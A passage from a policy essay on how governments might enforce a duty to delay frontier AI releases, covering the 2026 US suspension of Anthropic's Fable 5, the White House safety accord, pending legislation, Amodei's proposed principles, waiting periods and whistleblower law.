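In June 2026 the US government stopped a release without using any of these laws. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later, the government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards and fewer users. Anthropic could not immediately sort users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use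 of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Officials apparently believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards meant to stop people from using Fable 5 for hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Applying this standard to everyone, it said, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The White House considered the problem very serious but kept its evidence classified, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

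The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke its commitments.

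So a government can force a model off the market. In 2023, an order from Italy's data-protection authority had already led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. Neither Italy nor the United States was applying a law written for dangerous AI. Italy's order was about privacy, and the American order formally restricted only foreigners.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Anthropic's share sale, distinguishes the June order from a governed pause, which would apply to building the next model, take effect before release and follow a rule the company had accepted in advance. The order proves that the state can enforce a duty to hold back, but Anthropic could not have worked out beforehand what it was supposed to do. The imagined board likewise could not use this case to predict whether officials would object to its virus result.

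### Voluntary commitments to the White House

An executive order President Trump signed in June invites developers to offer new models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the order rules out "mandatory governmental licensing, pre-clearance, or permitting". That same month, however, the administration withdrew one release by emergency order.

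On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

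Reuters reported on 3 December that the accord's signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check. An auditor could tell the imagined board that its virus test was poor, but the accord gives nobody the power to stop the launch.

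### The bills before Congress

Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but that this could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. They would still face a president who has dismissed calls for regulation.

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would forbid developers to release the largest models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Developers who violated the ban would face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

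Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to block a model that had dangerous abilities and inadequate safeguards. The request would draw on an independent evaluator's assessment. According to The Next Web, the government would have to show an imminent catastrophic risk, evaluators would need no licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

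The virus result shows why the standard of proof matters. If officials had only a few alarming test runs as evidence, they would struggle to convince a judge by Monday that catastrophe was imminent. They might still fail after six weeks, even though the risk could be far above any sensible limit.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. He agreed that the standard must not be so high that officials never use the power, and said the company would revise the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and rejects it. He thinks officials should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. He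 also objects that the company would pick the evaluator, who may be the government's only source of information inside the company.

Mowshowitz is right that the delay should come first when the danger is irreversible, since a wrongly delayed company can launch later. But the Fable 5 episode supports Cimino's worry about abuse. A workable compromise would let officials impose a short delay immediately and require them to show their evidence to a judge within days.

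### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay Amodei asked for more than the October draft had. He wants any federal law to contain at least five elements:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company assesses the risks whenever it begins training a new frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private organizations that they license, test every frontier model.
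3. **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic gave METR voluntarily becomes compulsory for all frontier companies.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company waits before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government can slow development where safety has not kept up with what models can do.

He also wants the government to be able to block any release, internal training or internal use that poses "an unacceptable risk to the public". His June essay had asked only for a power over deployment, modelled on that of the Federal Aviation Administration. The broader power would do more than any of his other proposals to make the duty to refrain binding, because it would apply from training onwards and would not depend on a company's own framework.

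*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued when it fails to take reasonable care. Amodei would also apportion responsibility according to fault, which leaves little room for the strict liability that Weil proposes.

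The waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how a similar rule might work. The company would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. Staff could then use the model only for safety tests until a fixed number of days had passed. If they used a different version, its hash would not match. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named model early, for example to counter another model that was already doing damage.

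Such a wait would slow AI development less than it might seem, because research would continue with the best model that had completed its wait, which would be only slightly less capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing would provide an extra year or two.

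*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives similar figures. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Both sets of figures come from models built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, the point that other research continues during a delay is convincing, and it suggests that a waiting period is more valuable for testing than for slowing progress.

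### Staff who report dangers

Officials can't block a model if they don't know it is dangerous, and employees often know first. In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticized the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

Laws that protect whistleblowers usually cover reports of lawbreaking, which leaves a gap when releasing a dangerous model is legal. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by letting protected employees report "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has broken a law. They may report to the state's attorney general, federal officials or a manager who can act on the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on what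 they are doing about it.

But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. The company could not lawfully fire a member of the safety team for reporting the virus result, but an engineer who had seen the result by chance would have to rely on older and narrower protections. The law also does not protect employees who go to a newspaper. Since August 2026, EU rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI workers across the United States.

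### What would make the duty enforceable

Strict liability and insurance would give companies a reason to be careful, but neither would let anyone stop the imagined launch on Monday. Stopping it would take a statute that lets a public body block training, internal use or release. The statute would have to set the unacceptable level of risk in advance, or at least specify who sets it, and scale penalties to what the company stands to gain. Evaluators embedded in the company and staff with whistleblower protection would give the public body the information it needs to decide. Disclosure laws such as SB 53 are worth having because they make it possible to check whether a company keeps its promises, but they don't require the company to promise much.

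One objection to regulation is that an agency can come to serve the industry it supervises, which is known as regulatory capture. Boeing, for example, was given a role in certifying its own aircraft, and AI companies have more expertise and money than any agency they are likely to face. They influenced the law before a regulator existed, since both SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act lost their prohibitions after industry opposition. Public funding for evaluators, limits on their taking jobs at the companies, and a right for outsiders to challenge approvals in court would reduce the problem. Leaving the decision with the company would not, because even a captured agency is more independent than a company judging its own system.

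Foreign rivals are a more serious difficulty, because an American law cannot stop a Chinese laboratory. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that limits on American companies would also slow China, whose companies learn from American models and could steal their weights or methods. This is plausible while China is behind, but the limits would not hold China back for long. Lifland himself thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead, so he wants an international agreement. Without one, a national law can justify a delay of weeks or months, but it cannot safely hold back a whole industry for a decade.

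Officials also know less than the companies. Amodei raises this problem in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He says he opposed detailed rules in 2023 and 2024 because nobody yet knew which tests would reveal the real dangers. The science of testing is still poor, and Lifland expects that contested judgments about what to block will be unavoidable. He would still rather the government make them, because he does not trust companies to weigh the public's interests accurately against their own.

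Officials would not need to know more than the company if the law made the company show, before release, that the risk is below the limit. When nobody can tell whether the virus result is a fluke, this rule would block Monday's release, while a rule that officials must prove danger would allow it. Putting the burden of proof on the company would also give it a reason to pay for better tests.
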